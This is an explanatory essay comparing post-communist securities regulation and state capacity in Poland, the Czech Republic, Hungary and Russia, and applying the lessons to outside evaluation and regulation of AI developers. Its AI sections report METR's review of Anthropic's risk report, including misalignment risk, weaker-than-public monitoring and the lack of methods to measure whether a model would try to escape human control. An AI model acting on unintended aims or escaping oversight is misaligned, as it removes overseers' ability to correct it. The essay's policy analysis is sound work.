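A company also needs the government's permission to sell shares to the public. Poland made use of this requirement in March 1991, before it had much of a stock market, by passing a strict securities law and creating an independent commission to enforce it. The Czech Republic had 969 companies on its exchange by the end of 1993. An office in the finance ministry supervised them, and the government did not set up an independent commission until April 1998.

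*Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) compared the Polish and Czech markets and concluded that the one where the rules came first had worked better. As late as 1998, Shleifer had argued that institutions would follow private property.

### Similar countries, different rules

The comparison is useful because the two countries were alike in many other ways. Both left communism in 1989, freed most prices within about a year of each other and had nearly finished their basic reforms by 1994. Their courts were about equally weak. In a 1996 survey, confidence in the fair administration of justice scored 2.92 out of 6 in Poland and 2.93 in the Czech Republic, compared with 5.78 in New Zealand. Polish company law protected small shareholders slightly better, mainly because holders of 20 percent of the shares could elect a director, but Glaeser and colleagues thought this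 difference was too small to explain what followed.

The Polish and Czech governments had different attitudes to regulation. Václav Klaus said that Czech reform had meant applying "the economic philosophy of the University of Chicago". In Poland, Leszek Balcerowicz was just as committed to fast reform, but he thought a state was naturally competent to enforce the law, though not to run an industrial policy. Some outsiders preferred the Czech attitude. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, gave the Czech Republic its best possible score for regulation every year from 1994 to 1996, and Poland a middling one.

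The case for leaving markets alone drew on the work of the economist Ronald Coase. According to the Coase theorem, people will reach efficient arrangements by themselves if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Some of his followers concluded that shareholders need few special laws, because a company that wants their money can promise in its charter to treat them well. Glaeser and colleagues replied that somebody has to enforce the promise. A judge may have to decide whether a fact that managers hid was "material", or whether a bad deal was fraud or just bad luck. Deciding such questions takes a lot of work, and a judge with no training in finance has little reason to do it.

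| | Poland (law of 1991) | Czech Republic (law of 1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Independent commission | Office in the finance ministry |
| Offering shares to the public | Permission and a prospectus | Neither |
| Financial reports | Monthly, quarterly, half-yearly and annual | Annual |
| Other news | All material information | Significant bad news only |
| Large shareholdings | Owner must declare them from 10 percent upwards | No duty to declare |
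| Place of trading | On an exchange | Anywhere |
| Brokers | Exam, licence and a duty of "honest trading" | Easily obtained licence |
| Investment advisers | Exam and licence | No rules |

Many of the Polish rules applied to intermediaries, meaning the brokers, advisers, fund managers and banks that stand between companies and investors. The idea came from James Landis, who designed American securities regulation in the 1930s. Landis reasoned that a regulator could never watch every company and trade, but could watch a much smaller number of brokers and accountants. Those brokers and accountants would check the companies on the regulator's behalf, because they would lose their livelihoods if they lost their licences.

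The Czech government settled its rules before privatization began, when the investment funds that later profited from them did not yet exist, so lobbying does not explain why the rules were weak. In Hellman's account of partial reform, the winners keep bad rules in place whether or not they wrote them.

### How tunnelling worked

Many Czechs handed their vouchers to investment privatization funds, which held shares in companies for them. The funds were often involved in tunnelling, in which a firm's managers or controlling owners divert its assets at the expense of other shareholders. For example, if a fund controlled a glassworks worth 100 million crowns through a 40 percent stake and diverted all its assets to itself, the other shareholders would lose 60 million crowns.

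1. The managers of the fund and the managers of the glassworks set up a new company, perhaps abroad, which they control together.
2. The fund sells its stake, worth 40 million, to the new company for 15 million. The people who gave the fund their vouchers lose 25 million.
3. The glassworks sells the new company goods worth 30 million for 10 million. This costs the glassworks 20 million, and the owners of the other 60 percent of its shares bear 12 million of the loss.
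4. The managers are now 37 million richer, and the small investors in the fund and the glassworks are 37 million poorer.

Czech law did little to prevent this. The fund could sell its stake off the exchange at any price, and the bank that held the fund's shares had no duty to stop the sale. The new company did not have to disclose that it owned 40 percent of the glassworks, and its dealings with the glassworks might appear only in an annual report months later, if at all. A small shareholder who found out had almost no way to stop it in court.

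In Poland the scheme would have failed at the second step. Anyone intending to acquire a third or more of a company's votes had to make a public offer, and the commission could forbid an offer more than 10 percent below the recent average market price. The fund's bank also had to refuse instructions that broke the law. The third step would have been easier to get away with, since no regulator can check the price of every load of glass. But a company had to publish all material information and report its finances every month.

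### What happened to the two markets

Glaeser and colleagues collected these figures for the end of each year:

| Year | Companies listed, Poland | Companies listed, Czech Republic | Market value as share of GDP, Poland | Market value as share of GDP, Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 9 | – | 0.2% | – |
| 1994 | 44 | 1,024 | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| 1995 | 65 | 1,698 | 3.8% | 30.8% |
| 1996 | 83 | 1,628 | 6.2% | 32.0% |
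| 1997 | 143 | 320 | 9.0% | 24.6% |
| 1998 | 218 | 283 | 14.1% | 24.2% |

The collapse in Czech listings is weak evidence. Voucher privatization had put these companies on the exchange whether or not anyone wanted to trade them, and nearly all the ones that disappeared came from a "free market" section with hardly any disclosure and little trading. The main section's decline from 62 companies in 1995 to 10 in 1998 is more worrying, because its shares were supposed to be the most actively traded.

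The best evidence is the number of companies that used the market to raise money. In Poland, 136 new private companies sold shares to the public for cash between 1991 and 1998, as did 50 companies that the state was privatizing. No company did so on the Prague exchange. Poland had nearly four times as many people, but at the same rate per person, the Czech market would have had about 37 private offerings. The Czech count leaves out some sales of new shares to existing shareholders, for which there were no figures, and one mobile phone company that raised $134 million in London.

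These results took a long time to appear. Only four private companies had sold shares in Warsaw by the end of 1993, and 103 of the 136 offerings came in the last three years. In 1994 the Czech market was almost five times as large as the Polish one relative to GDP. Anyone who judged the two approaches after three years would probably have recommended the Czech one.

The Polish commission also used its powers. In 1994 the brokerage arm of Bank Śląski, the country's largest broker, favoured insiders when it allocated the bank's shares. The commission revoked its brokerage licence over the finance ministry's objections. When the conglomerate Elektrim omitted from a prospectus an agreement to sell shares cheaply, the commission referred the case to a prosecutor. Outside shareholders then used company law to try to change the board, and the top manager had to step down. They could act because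 the securities law had given them grounds for complaint.

### Judges, regulators and the cost of finding out

Why would a regulator punish such conduct when a judge might not? Glaeser and colleagues answered with a model of an official who must decide whether to punish people suspected of breaking a rule. A fraction p of the suspects are guilty. The official values a correct decision at b, which stands for self-respect and the respect of colleagues. The official also gets a career reward a for every punishment, deserved or not. Finding out the truth costs the official c in time and effort. There are three possible strategies, with these average payoffs per case:

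- leniency, or letting everybody go: (1 − p)b
- abuse, or punishing everybody: a + pb
- search, or investigating and then deciding correctly: b + pa − c

Suppose that 30 percent of suspects are guilty and that b is 10.

| Reward a | Cost c | Leniency | Abuse | Search | Official's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 6 | Leniency |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7.2 | Search |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 7.8 | Abuse |
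| 0 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 | Search |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 9.8 | Search |

The official in the top row is like an independent judge who gains nothing from convictions and finds financial cases hard. This judge lets everyone go, because most suspects are innocent and investigating isn't worth the effort. A moderate reward for punishing makes investigating worthwhile, but with a slightly larger one the official no longer cares who is guilty. When c is 4, a has to be between about 3.3 and 4.3, which is a narrow range for a government to hit when designing a new agency.

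When information is easier to get, a much wider range of rewards leads the official to investigate. When c is 2, the official investigates at any reward a from zero to about 7. When c is 5, no reward leads the official to investigate. The official lets everybody go if a is below 4 and punishes everybody if it is above 4. Making a regulator tougher before anyone can easily find out the facts therefore only replaces letting the guilty go with punishing the innocent.

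Better judges would also help. With c at 4 and no reward for punishing, a judge would investigate once b rose above about 13. But building the training and prestige of a judiciary can take decades, and the transition countries needed a stock market sooner.

The model's results are less clear-cut once people respond to enforcement. If officials punish the innocent and the guilty alike, nobody gains by obeying, so more people break the rule. Each official then has more reason to assume that a suspect is guilty. In some cases this makes either honest investigation or indiscriminate punishment self-sustaining, much as owners' expectations of one another did in Hoff and Stiglitz's model of asset stripping.

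On this reading, Poland raised *a* by giving the commission a single job, and lowered *c* by making companies and intermediaries disclose more. The Czech finance ministry had many other jobs and received much less information. But nobody measured *a*, *b* or *c* in either country, and Poland changed incentives and information at the same time, so we can't tell from the comparison which had the larger effect.

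### How much one pair of countries can prove

The two countries differed in more than their securities laws, and mass privatization is the obvious rival explanation for the Czech results. It filled the exchange with companies that had not chosen to list and were not seeking new capital, and it gave shares to millions of people who had never owned any. Glaeser and colleagues replied that privatized Czech firms generally did better than those still owned by the state. They added that a relatively small number of funds and related intermediaries did much of the tunnelling, so a regulator could have monitored them without monitoring a thousand companies.

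This reply is good but incomplete. A Czech commission set up in 1991 might have stopped the worst funds, but it would have had to learn its job while supervising a market of hundreds of companies. The Polish commission oversaw nine listed companies at the end of its first year and 22 at the end of its third, partly because disputes had slowed large-scale privatization. It also limited entry to the mutual fund business for several years. Poland had both a strict early law and a market that grew slowly, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

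Defenders of the Czech approach could also point out that its market stayed larger relative to GDP, with more listed companies. Czech reformers had expected to float everything and let the best firms survive. Glaeser and colleagues objected that tunnelling does not let the best firms survive, because a profitable firm is the most attractive one to rob. They also thought a stock market should help firms raise capital, which the Czech one did not. Still, *Coase v. the Coasians* (Johnson and Shleifer 1999), a version of the same paper, exaggerated in describing "a near collapse" of a market that was still worth about 24 percent of GDP.

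Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that Czech firms were raising money elsewhere, since Czech banks lent mostly to the largest firms and had huge bad loans. But economic growth could have driven the stock market, rather than the other way around. Polish industrial output rose by 73 percent between 1991 and 1998 while Czech output fell slightly, and a growing economy has more companies that want to sell shares.

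Boettke, Stringham and Clark rejected the conclusion altogether in *Are Regulations the Answer for Emerging Stock Markets?* They argued that government intervention had held back the Czech market from the beginning, that Poland's lead was less impressive than it looked, and that Czech regulators seemed unqualified and badly motivated. The last point fits the enforcement model fairly well, in which the problem was the finance ministry's lack of interest. It counts more strongly against the assumption that a government can create a good regulator whenever it wants one.

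From 1996 the Czech government required large shareholders to identify themselves, regulated the funds more strictly and restricted trading away from the exchange. According to Stringham and Boettke (2006), in *The failings of legal centralism for helping stock markets in transition*, these reforms did not create much confidence among investors. They blamed the difficulty of ordering companies to serve their shareholders, which requires officials to judge whether managers are making the best business decisions. Most of the Polish rules avoided this problem by requiring companies to publish facts and intermediaries to follow procedures, both of which officials could check without judging business decisions. The Czech rules may also have failed because they came too late, if trust is harder to restore than to keep.

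Hungary's 1990 securities law required permission and a prospectus for new shares, as in Poland, and regulated the banks that held shares for funds. But it required only annual accounts, let large owners stay anonymous and had almost no rules for individual brokers. By 1998, five new private companies had listed in Budapest, three of them under foreign control. Hungarian companies raised about $80 million on the market in 1997 and 1998, compared with over $2 billion in Poland.

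These results put Hungary between the other two, as its rules would suggest. One survey also rated Hungary's legal framework clearly above Poland's, so courts alone do not explain Poland's lead. But Hungary had sold many of its firms to foreigners, who could bring in their own capital. Its stock market was also worth 29 percent of GDP in 1998, a larger share than in Poland or the Czech Republic, mostly because of a few highly valued companies. Johnson's review from around the same time, *Coase and the Reform of Securities Markets*, cites a survey of lawyers in 21 post-communist countries that also linked shareholder protection to larger stock markets. The survey covers more countries, but it can't rule out that richer or better-governed countries had both stronger protection and larger markets.

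### What Poland settled early and what it left open

The Polish law established from the start who would regulate the market, who needed a licence and how the commission could punish people who broke the rules. The commission could fine an intermediary or withdraw its licence without going to court. The intermediary could appeal, but then it, rather than the commission, had to wait for the slow Polish courts.

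The law was less specific about details. Regulations of the commission and the stock exchange, not the statute, required monthly reports, so the two bodies could change this requirement without asking parliament. The commission also decided what "honest trading" meant as cases came up. In the terms used for AI, Poland's early regime was comprehensive in its institutions and powers, but some of its rules could change with experience.

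Johnson warned that a strong regulator may act capriciously and undermine economic freedom, and the flexibility of a vague duty such as "honest trading" makes that easier. Poland seems to have avoided the problem, perhaps because companies could appeal to courts that were slow but not corrupt.

### AI evaluators and what companies show them

In AI, the closest equivalent to Landis's intermediaries is a small group of outside evaluators who test models and review companies' safety claims. Because there are few leading developers, one evaluator can cover much of the industry. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit METR assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

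But these evaluators get their access from the companies rather than a regulator. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from very low to low.

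In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

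Jurkovic and colleagues based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such reviewers can spot a weak argument or a worrying example, but they can't easily discover a problem that the company's staff missed or did not write down. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. For an earlier assessment, described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluator had also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Unlike Anthropic, a Polish broker could not choose how much to show the commission from one inspection to the next.

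Access then improved considerably. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff moved into its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team's first results, published in November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They included METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

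Outsiders could not check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and METR could each read in August. The public report described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher.

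Polish disclosures, by contrast, were public, so Elektrim's shareholders could read that something was wrong and act on it. AI companies have better reasons than Elektrim had to keep some facts private, because details of a safeguard can help someone get around it. But if only the evaluator sees the evidence, everyone else has to trust the evaluator, so the evaluator's independence matters even more than a Warsaw broker's did.

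In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered no. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last objection is the most serious for the comparison with banking, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

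In the enforcement model, this matters even if every evaluator is honest, because an evaluator that might lose its access by reporting bad news has a negative a. In the earlier example where information is easy to get (c = 2), an official with an a of −4 would get 7 from leniency and only 6.8 from searching. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially, which should help, but they would still depend on it for access. So far METR has published several conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, so the pressure has evidently not silenced it. A law that gave accredited evaluators a right of access and removed the company's veto would make evaluation depend less on the goodwill of both sides.

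Access would not be enough if evaluators did not know what to look for. Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people were talking about "auditing" AI companies before the science could support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. Polish regulators could ask for monthly accounts because accountants already broadly agreed on what accounts should contain. For AI, c may still be so high that strong sanctions for failing a safety test would punish companies more or less at random.

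This is a reason to introduce penalties in stages. A legislature could now penalize companies for refusing an evaluator access, hiding an incident or publishing a figure that contradicts their private one, because a regulator can already tell whether they have done so. It could wait to penalize companies for a model's test results until evaluators agree on the tests, and let the regulator set the reporting rules in the meantime, as the Polish commission did.

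AI companies are already large, so legislators can't put the regulator first, as Poland did. They are closer to the Czech government of 1998, which created its independent commission when the market was already several years old. But Poland also required companies to get permission each time they brought new shares to the market, and a government could similarly require an outside evaluation each time an AI company wants to release a new model.

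## State capacity: laws on paper and laws enforced

A government that wants an outside evaluation before each AI release needs officials who can recognize a bad evaluation and refuse permission for the release. This requires state capacity, the ability of a government to carry out and enforce its own rules, which depends on staff, skill, money, information and independence. Poland's securities commission had enough of these to supervise a market of nine companies. Other post-communist governments passed laws they could not enforce.

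A large state may have little capacity. The Soviet government employed almost everybody in some form, but by 1990 it could not make suppliers honour their delivery contracts. Hamm, King and Stuckler (2012), in *Mass Privatization, State Capacity, and Economic Growth in Post-Communist Countries*, take their idea of a strong state from two sociologists. Max Weber thought a bureaucracy worked well when it had enough money, rules that kept officials from using their office for private gain, and educated staff who shared a pride in their work. Michael Mann used the term "infrastructural power" for a state's ability to reach into society and achieve its aims.

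A strict law doesn't show that a state can enforce it. Suppose one country fines offenders $100 and catches 2 percent of them, while another fines them $10 and catches half. Offenders lose an average of $2 in the first country and $5 in the second, so the first country's law deters people less even though its fine is ten times larger.

### Written protection and working courts

In *Law and Finance in Transition Economies*, Pistor, Raiser and Gelfer (2000) scored post-communist countries separately on how well their laws protected shareholders and creditors and on how effective their legal institutions were. They then compared how much legal protections and effective institutions helped firms raise outside funding. Effective institutions mattered much more, although governments had greatly improved the written laws.

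Courts are hard to rate independently of the economy, because people may think better of them when business is going well. Countries that copy similar laws will also get similar scores for their written laws, so those scores can't explain much of the difference between them. But neither problem easily accounts for Russia, where managers routinely violated shareholders' rights even though the country had imported the most sophisticated company law in the region.

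People can also choose not to use the courts. Hay, Shleifer and Vishny (1996) argued that people will accept a legal system only once it outcompetes private ways of enforcing agreements. Suppose a trader is owed 100. If going to court costs 20 and succeeds half the time, it is worth 30 on average. If a private enforcer always collects but keeps 40, the trader gets 60 and has no reason to go to court. Judges then get less practice, and the next trader has less reason to trust them.

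### Why borrowed laws often work badly

Post-communist governments took much of their new law from Western Europe and the United States. Lawyers call borrowed laws legal transplants. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard studied earlier transplants, mostly from the nineteenth century, to find out why some worked better than others.

Their explanation starts from the idea that people must understand a law before they can use it. Even with a rule against stealing, a judge has to decide whether it covers someone who takes too much from a common pasture. Judges who know the rule's purpose will answer such questions more consistently than judges who have only the translated text. If people find the rulings arbitrary, they stop using the courts, and nobody demands better courts.

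Berkowitz and colleagues therefore divided countries by how they had received their law. "Receptive" countries had adapted it to local conditions or already knew its basic principles. Japan was receptive because it introduced Western ideas gradually through court cases. It drafted codes on the French model, then chose a mainly German one and allowed for local custom. Colombia, by contrast, copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. It dropped the rule that companies needed state approval, apparently without considering the rule's purpose, and restored it at the end of the century, when most other countries had relaxed such rules.

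Berkowitz and colleagues studied 49 countries, none of them post-communist. Ten had developed their own legal systems, 11 were receptive transplants and 28 were unreceptive transplants. They combined survey ratings of courts, corruption, the rule of law and the risk of losing property or contracts into one index of "legality". Receptive transplants scored about as well as the countries where the laws came from. Unreceptive transplants scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a larger gap than that associated with receiving French rather than English law. The estimates imply that a gap of this size is associated with about 63 percent lower income per person.

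The text of the laws does not explain the gap, because written investor protection was about equally good across the groups. But the groups differed in other ways. Of the 21 countries that were receptive or had developed their own law, 18 belonged to the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, compared with four of the 28 unreceptive ones. The analysis controls for OECD membership, but there are too few exceptions to separate its effect reliably from that of the group a country was in. The receptive group also includes former British colonies where European settlers took over, bringing much more than a legal system.

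A country that copies the EU's AI Act could have Colombia's problem. The Act relies on methods from European product-safety law, such as conformity assessment, in which a maker shows before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. European officials and testing firms have used these methods for decades on toys and machinery. In a country without such firms, few people would know how to comply with the same law or check that others had.

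### Hungary's automatic bankruptcy rule

A simple rule in Hungary's bankruptcy law overwhelmed the courts. From January 1992, if a firm had a debt of any size more than 90 days overdue, its managers had eight days to file for reorganization or liquidation. Managers who failed to file risked prosecution, according to *Revisiting Hungary's Bankruptcy Episode* (Bonin and Schaffer, 1999), which called the rule "legislative shock therapy".

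Under the rule, officials didn't have to decide which firms were failing, and creditors didn't have to press for their money. But it also forced healthy firms to file for bankruptcy. Suppose a furniture maker owes a sawmill 5 million forints, and a shop owes the furniture maker 8 million. If the shop pays late, the furniture maker may have to pay the sawmill late, and its managers must then file for bankruptcy even though the firm is owed more than it owes. The sawmill, still waiting for its 5 million, could then have to file too.

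Hungarian courts received about 10,000 petitions for liquidation in 1992 but announced the start of only 2,227 liquidations. In 1993 they received 7,242 petitions and announced 2,593 liquidations. Not all of this gap was backlog, since a court may reject a petition or receive several against the same firm. But including reorganizations, the number of cases soon passed 25,000, far more than legislators had expected. Hungary dropped the automatic trigger after 18 months, following fierce political debate.

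The episode also built capacity. Gray, Schlorke and Szanyi (1996) studied a random sample of cases from the first two years and interviewed judges, liquidators and firms. They found that the law had "indisputably" spurred institution building in the courts, the banks and the bankruptcy trustee profession. They also thought it might have broadly succeeded in separating viable firms from unviable ones. People learned to handle bankruptcies because they suddenly had thousands of them. We don't know whether they would have learned as much from a quarter of the cases, with fewer healthy firms in court.

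Hungary corrected its mistake quickly, but frequent correction has drawbacks too. The 1991 act is still in force, and legislators have amended it more than 150 times, or over four times a year on average, according to Chambers' *Insolvency 2025* (2025). The guide concludes that the law has lost its original coherence.

### A company law designed for weak courts

Reinier Kraakman and Bernard Black, two American law professors, helped develop the model statute on which Russia based its law on joint-stock companies, and they tried to write a law that would hardly need courts. In *A Self-Enforcing Model of Corporate Law* (1996), they argued that countries like Russia should not import company law from rich ones, where courts, markets and business customs all restrain managers. Russia had few such restraints, and one group of insiders controlled the typical company. Kraakman and Black therefore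 designed rules about how a company makes decisions, so that large outside shareholders could protect themselves.

One of their devices was mandatory cumulative voting for directors. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and seven directors. Insiders own 600 shares and an outside fund owns 400. If shareholders vote on each seat separately, the insiders win all seven. Under cumulative voting, each share carries seven votes, which its owner can concentrate on a few candidates. The fund has 2,800 votes and can give three candidates about 933 each. The insiders have 4,200, so they can't give five candidates more than 840 each. The fund is therefore sure of three seats, and its directors can see the accounts and warn others of problems.

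Another rule required both the board and the shareholders to approve any deal in which an insider had a personal interest, such as buying machines from a company owned by a director's brother. A Russian court only had to check whether both votes had taken place, whereas an American court might have to work out whether the price was fair.

These rules worked only if an outsider held a large enough stake. On a board with seven seats, a shareholder needs more than 12.5 percent of the votes to be sure of electing one director. Few outside shareholders had obtained that much in Russia's voucher auctions. The law also came after the voucher programme had ended, too late to affect who received the shares.

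The rules also relied on somebody to count the votes honestly. Managers who control the list of shareholders can leave the fund off it, or hold the meeting without telling the fund. The fund then has to go to court after all. Nysten-Haarala (2001), in *Russian Enterprises and Company Law in Transition*, found that Russian managers easily evaded or ignored the protections for minority shareholders.

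Four years after their article, the two designers and the Russian lawyer Anna Tarassova acknowledged in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* that they had hoped fast mass privatization would revive the economy (Kraakman, Black and Tarassova 2000). They now thought it likely to lead to "massive self-dealing" unless a country already had good institutions to control it. A country just leaving central planning would hardly ever have them. In Russia, they added, the sale of the largest companies made things worse, because the buyers used their new wealth to corrupt the government and block reform. High taxes, organised crime and hostile officials also made honest business less rewarding.

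This verdict counts more against the privatization programme than against the company law. No Russian companies operated under a more conventional statute, so we can't tell whether one would have done better, and a law that left more to judges would probably have done worse. Weak courts may not be the whole explanation, because Russian insiders had more to gain from cheating than Polish ones. Suppose a court catches one cheat in five and fines each one it catches 100. The expected fine of 20 will deter a manager who could steal 10, but not one who could steal 1,000. The capacity a government needs therefore depends on what it is trying to prevent, and the same court might deter theft at a glassworks but not at an oil company.

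### Where capacity came from

Few governments are eager to pay for their own oversight. In *Rebuilding Leviathan*, Grzymala-Busse (2012) asked why some post-communist governments did. The book compares Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia. All nine privatized state firms, but only some set up independent regulation of the sales.

Grzymala-Busse attributes the differences in oversight between post-communist states to party competition. Governments facing an opposition that could credibly replace them built audit offices, passed civil service laws and appointed ombudsmen, and some even let the opposition run these bodies. Governing parties that faced a weaker threat could delay oversight while claiming to support it.

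Suppose a governing party gains 10 from a state without oversight while it holds power, and loses 15 if its rivals hold power without oversight. If p is its chance of losing the next election, it should prefer oversight when 15p is greater than 10(1 − p), or when p is above 40 percent, so a party that feels safe will put oversight off.

The prospect of joining the EU also encouraged oversight, but all nine countries had that prospect, so it can't easily explain the differences between them. Reverse causation is harder to rule out. A party that can spend state money on its campaigns has a better chance of keeping its rivals weak, so a lack of oversight may also reduce competition. With only nine countries, it is difficult to tell whether weak oversight or weak competition came first.

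Hamm and colleagues blamed mass privatization for governments' loss of capacity. A government that gives its firms away receives no payment for them, loses their profits, and has to collect taxes from new owners who may hide their income. It then has less money for the courts and regulators that the new private economy needs. In a summary published by the University of Cambridge, Lawrence King called the result "a vicious cycle of a failing state and economy".

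Their main test covered 25 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2000. They found that mass privatization lowered growth, state capacity and the protection of property rights, and that government spending was about 20 percent lower in countries that used it. They also used a World Bank survey of managers at more than 3,500 firms in 24 countries. In countries with mass privatization, newly privatized firms were less likely than state firms to restructure, and more likely to barter and to fall behind on their taxes.

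Lower spending is only a rough sign of lost capacity, since a government that stops subsidizing bankrupt factories also spends less. The causation could also run the other way, because a state too weak to organise proper sales has more reason to hand out vouchers, and the Russian state had already lost control of its firms to their managers. The Czech Republic also gave away much of its industry, yet it had one of the smallest declines in income. Hamm and colleagues themselves cite two statistical studies that found voucher privatization good for growth. King and Stuckler's earlier finding about death rates did not hold up when other researchers recalculated it, so this finding needs an independent check too.

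The firm survey is more convincing because it compares firms within the same countries. It also fits the finding by Brown and colleagues that privatized Russian firms were less productive in the late 1990s than they would have been under state ownership. Some early supporters of fast privatization later changed their minds about the order of reform. Hamm and colleagues quote the free-market economist Milton Friedman as saying in 2002 that "the rule of law is probably more basic than privatization".

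### The capacity of AI oversight bodies

The European Union, Britain and the United States each have a public body that works on the most advanced AI models. The figures below date from 2024 and 2025, and budgets and staff may have changed considerably since then.

The European Commission planned for about 140 staff in its AI Office in 2024 and reported more than 125 in 2025. But only one of the office's five original units was devoted to AI safety, and others promoted research and the use of AI, so fewer people than that could examine a model. In 2025 the office also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety.

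Britain's AI Security Institute had more technical strength. It reported in 2025 that it had £66 million a year, priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and more than 100 technical staff, some recruited from leading AI companies. The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that specialises in measurement. Congress gave it up to $10 million in 2024, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

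Capacity depends on legal powers as well as money and staff. The British and American bodies both started without a legal right to inspect a company's models, and tested them by agreement with the developers. The British institute therefore had the expertise to assess more than it had a right to see. The AI Act provides powers to demand documents, examine models and fine companies, but the EU AI Office had fewer specialists and could not easily assess everything it was entitled to see. Adding 50 engineers would help the EU office a great deal, but it would do less for an institute that companies could refuse access.

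### Simpler rules or a stronger agency first

A legislature whose regulator is weak can write rules that need little enforcement, or it can build up the regulator before giving it much to enforce. Hungary's bankruptcy law shows a risk of the first approach. The duty to file was simple, but every filing gave a judge a hard case. An AI law that required companies to report every incident would also be easy to write, but someone would still have to decide which reports mattered.

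The number of companies a law covers therefore matters as much as its wording. Suppose a regulator has 50 reviewers, and each can properly examine eight safety reports a year. If 2,000 companies must each file one report a year, the regulator can examine only a fifth of them. If only the 20 largest developers must report, the regulator has two and a half reviewers per company, with time left to visit offices and repeat some of the tests.

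Kraakman and Black's approach would give the power to check developers to people who already have a reason to use it. A business customer could refuse to buy a model without an independent test report, and a company that rents out computing power could refuse to train one for an unregistered developer. But while a shareholder who is robbed owns part of the company, most people who would suffer from an AI-assisted cyberattack have no contract with the developer and no vote on its board. Customers and suppliers may also gain from a risky model, so self-enforcing rules will probably protect them better than they protect the public.

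Building the agency first avoids the flood of cases and lets officials learn before their mistakes do much harm. The British institute did roughly this, learning to test models before it had powers over anyone. But an agency built this way may never get enforcement powers. By Grzymala-Busse's reasoning, a government that expects to stay in office has little reason to create a strong watchdog, and the AI companies would have time to organise against one. An agency with no duties to enforce also gets less practice with real cases, which is mainly how Hungary's courts learned.

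It would make more sense to start the rules and the regulator together, on a small scale. The first law could cover only the largest developers and the few duties that officials can already check, such as giving evaluators access. The same law could fund the regulator through a fee on those developers, set by statute so that neither they nor a hostile minister could easily cut it. It could also give the opposition a say in appointing the regulator's head, as some post-communist governments did with their audit offices.

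A fixed date for extending the duties to smaller companies is harder to block than a requirement that the regulator have enough staff first, provided the law already includes the budget for the extra reviewers. The staffing requirement would avoid Hungary's mistake, but opponents could block the extension by underfunding the regulator.

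## Lock-in and provisional rules

A fixed date for the next stage makes that stage harder to block, but also harder to correct if the plan is wrong. Advocates of voucher privatization wanted their reform to be irreversible, but legislators who do not yet understand AI well may have more to fear from their own mistakes.

Institutional lock-in occurs when an early arrangement persists because changing it has become difficult or because somebody can block the change. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses "lock-in" more strictly, for a past choice that effectively rules out the alternatives. Few laws are locked in that firmly. Legislators can usually change a law if they are willing to accept the difficulties, so it is more useful to ask what makes a law hard to change.

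### Three sources of lock-in

One source of lock-in is the amendment procedure. If changing a rule takes two-thirds of parliament, a 60 percent majority that dislikes the rule cannot change it. Another source is the groups that defend a rule, such as Hellman's early winners, who can block a change even when it needs only a simple majority.

The third source is expectations. People plan around a rule, and the more they have invested in it, the more it costs them to switch, even to a clearly better one. Suppose a better format for safety reports would save AI companies 10 million a year in total. In the first year, switching costs 20 million, which they recover in two years. Ten years later, they have built software and trained staff around the old format, so switching costs 200 million and takes 20 years to pay off. By then, even companies that dislike the old format may oppose the new one.

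Each source of lock-in needs a different remedy. An easier amendment procedure helps a majority that falls short of a supermajority, but it doesn't help against a lobby that has persuaded the majority. An expiry date may help in that case, because the lobby then has to win a vote to keep the rule. When everybody has adapted to a rule, the legislature can give long notice of a change or pay part of the cost of switching.

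The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that early arrangements are especially likely to persist in politics. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political* (2008), his reasons include that people have to act together to change anything, that those in office can use their power to gain more, and that politics is too complex and opaque for people to see easily what has gone wrong.

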